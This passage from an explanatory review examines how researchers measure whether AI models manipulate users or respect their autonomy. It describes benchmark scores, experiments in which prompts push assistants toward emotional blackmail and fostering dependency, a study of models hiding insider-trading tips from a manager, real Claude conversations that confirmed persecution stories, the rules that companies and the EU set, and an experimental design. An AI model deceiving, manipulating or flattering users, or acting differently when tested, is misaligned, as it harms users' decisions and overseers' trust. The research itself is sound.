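The test of value manipulation might involve a user who cares a great deal about palindromes and has to give up money for them. A model scores well if it accepts this and helps, and badly if it steers the user toward the money. Meta's models averaged 56.2 and xAI's 52.0, while Anthropic's averaged 25.1, the lowest of any developer, even though its models supported users' agency best overall. On deferring important decisions, Anthropic's models scored 59.5, Google's 42.5, Meta's 30.3, OpenAI's 26.1 and xAI's 17.8.

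The same habit may raise a model's score on one of these two tests and lower it on the other. A model that simply does what users ask will respect a user's unusual values, but it will also decide whether she should quit her job if she asks it to. Sturgeon and colleagues explain the results for xAI's Grok models this way. A single score for respecting autonomy would hide the difference between a model's results on the two tests.

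The scores also depend on debatable judgements about what respect requires. A user may have good reasons for asking a model to decide for her, but the model still loses marks if it agrees. When 468 people rated a sample of the replies, a typical rater's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. The scoring model's agreement with the average human rating was higher, at 0.58.

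The newest models in the study date from 2025, and a developer's later models can behave quite differently from its earlier ones. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5 on maintaining social boundaries, and its later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7.

### Changing the assistant's goal

If an assistant chooses messages for their effect on its goal, giving it a different goal should change the messages. Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CogManip* with DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. One set of instructions told the assistant to push a particular option, prolong the conversation or make the user more dependent. Another told it to be objective and respect the user's autonomy. GPT-4o played the user for four rounds of conversation about matters such as purchases and life plans, and also scored the assistant from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative strategies.

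DeepSeek-V3.2's score for encouraging dependency rose by 0.70 under the first set and fell by 1.41 under the second. Its score for emotional blackmail rose by 0.36 and fell by 1.03, respectively. With GPT-5.4, neither set made much difference to how well the simulated user resisted. This stability is reassuring only if an assistant already behaves well, and GPT-5.4 had a lower overall manipulation score than DeepSeek-V3.2. But a simulated user has no real wants for an assistant to override, so these results are better evidence of the assistants' tactics than of their effects on people.

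*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) shows why such an experiment doesn't establish that a model has taken up the goal as its own. Two openly available models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, played a trading program called Alpha that had received a secret tip about a merger and traded on it. Alpha then had to report whether it had received non-public information. Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model favoured the false answer before it answered, because models choose words partly at random and can give the less likely answer.

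Both models favoured concealment more when the manager reading the report didn't already know about the tip, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. So the chance to mislead someone affected what the models favoured, but the size of the effect depended heavily on how Shkolnikov worded the question. With positive wording it was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen, but with negative wording it was only 8 and 1.

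Telling Alpha to maximise returns also increased concealment. It did so slightly even when concealing the tip would lose money, although the instruction should have reduced concealment in that case if the models had been pursuing that goal. Shkolnikov treats this result as exploratory. The instruction may have worked partly as a cue to play a ruthless trader.

In the last experiment, one prompt gave Alpha a reason to conceal the tip, and another also told it how. Spelling out the tactic increased the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen.

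Each of these experiments changes the prompt, so it can show how the prompt affects a model's behavior but not whose objective that behavior serves. The model might get the objective from the prompt, repeat a pattern from its training data that the prompt triggers, or have an objective of its own that only some prompts bring out. All three could produce the same results. Similarly, if a shoe store's assistant pushes customers toward blue shoes only when the owner asks for more blue sales, an inspector can tell that the owner's instruction matters but not whether the assistant has any goal of its own.

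The shopper gets nagged wherever the assistant's objective came from. The source matters more to whoever has to fix the assistant, because removing the instruction may not help if the objective came from something else.

### How users rate these conversations

Users could judge the assistant themselves, and developers already train models partly on users' approval. *Who's in Charge?* gives a reason for caution. Researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude in one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In some, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it called someone in the user's life "toxic", or wrote romantic messages that the user apparently sent word for word.

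Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which could distort beliefs, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent). But about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion.

The researchers also examined conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. If the conversations themselves caused the higher ratings, training on those ratings would encourage more such conversations.

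People often rate a conversation before they have seen its consequences. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others may have had similar regrets and not returned to say so. But high ratings don't prove that these users were mistaken. The researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion rather than actual distortion, and they acknowledge that the ratings may reflect a lasting desire to defer to someone else.

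### What the rules forbid

Anthropic's *Claude new constitution* explains that the company generally prefers broad principles to specific rules, which can work badly in unanticipated situations, but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes behaviour. Under the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, its AI model Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. The constitution also says that if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong, a check that resembles the hidden-influence account of manipulation.

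In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI promises not to let its models be used for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. That promise concerns what people do with the models. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version, describes a rule for the models themselves, which should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. This rule seems to cover one-sided facts as well as nagging, because an assistant can follow an agenda without saying anything false. But developers and users can override most of the guidelines within limits that OpenAI sets, so a shopper's protection depends partly on whether the shop can turn this rule off.

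The European Union's AI Act contains a ban on manipulation that has applied since February 2025. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, quote a draft from June 2023, and the final Act keeps its main conditions:

1. An AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
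3. She makes a decision that she would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm to her or others, or is likely to.

(A separate clause covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, and it also requires significant harm.)

The first two conditions concern the route and the third is a counterfactual, but a system breaks the ban only if it meets all four. If a shopper wants red shoes, pressuring her to buy blue ones may well meet the first three, but ending up with the wrong shoes is hardly significant harm. The ban also doesn't cover a guilt trip that fails, because it doesn't change her decision. Anthropic's rule covers both cases because it forbids the technique itself. The Google DeepMind researchers also used a lower threshold than significant harm, partly because harming participants would be unethical and partly because small harms to many people can add up.

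Franklin and colleagues criticise the draft for protecting behaviour but not preferences. A system could change what someone wants long before this affects what she does, and by then it may be hard to connect the two. They also propose that an informed decision must, among other things, be free of manipulation. This risks making the ban circular, because the ban uses informed decisions to identify the manipulation it forbids.

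### A test that varies what people want

None of these studies randomly assigned people different wants and compared their choices. This would be the most direct way to measure responsiveness, meaning how much a person's choice would differ if she wanted something else.

An experimenter could set up the confusing shoe shop, give each shopper a blue or red card at random, and promise her a bonus if she leaves with shoes of that colour. Because the cards are random, this is an intervention on what she wants. Some shoppers would get no help, some a balanced fact sheet, some an assistant whose only goal is to help, and some an assistant instructed to sell blue shoes. The experimenter would then calculate each group's responsiveness by comparing how often blue-card and red-card shoppers buy blue. If responsiveness in the fact-sheet group is 0.80, as it was with balanced facts earlier, and 100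 shoppers in that group hold each card, the margin of error is about 0.08.

The test would detect fixed pressure toward blue and one-sided facts, because both score far below balanced facts. But an assistant that works out which card each shopper holds and presses her toward that colour would score highest.

A second stage could catch this assistant by showing each conversation to a new shopper with the opposite card. Pressure toward blue still pushes her toward blue, even though she wants red. With the message held fixed, the assistant's responsiveness falls from 0.90 to 0. If the nagging has no effect on someone reading another shopper's conversation, the score falls to about 0.20, as with silence. Balanced facts still help after the swap, because knowing which pair only looks blue under the shop's lamps is useful whichever colour a shopper wants.

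Some good advice would score poorly under the swap. Suppose a shopper says she wants blue, and the assistant answers only "take the pair on the left". This helps her but could mislead someone who wants red, so the experimenter would have to read the low-scoring conversations before counting them against the assistant.

The bonus also keeps each shopper's want fixed, so the test doesn't cover assistants that work by changing what people want. The experimenter could record people's real colour preferences beforehand instead of handing out cards. But people who prefer red may differ from people who prefer blue in other ways, and the experimenter would have to decide whether to use their preferences from before or after the conversation.

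A single visit also can't show whether someone will come to depend on the assistant over several months, and a model that detects the test may behave differently in a real shop. Someone would still have to read the messages to catch an assistant that gives balanced facts but makes shoppers feel foolish for hesitating, because it could still score 0.80 as long as the insults didn't affect what they bought.
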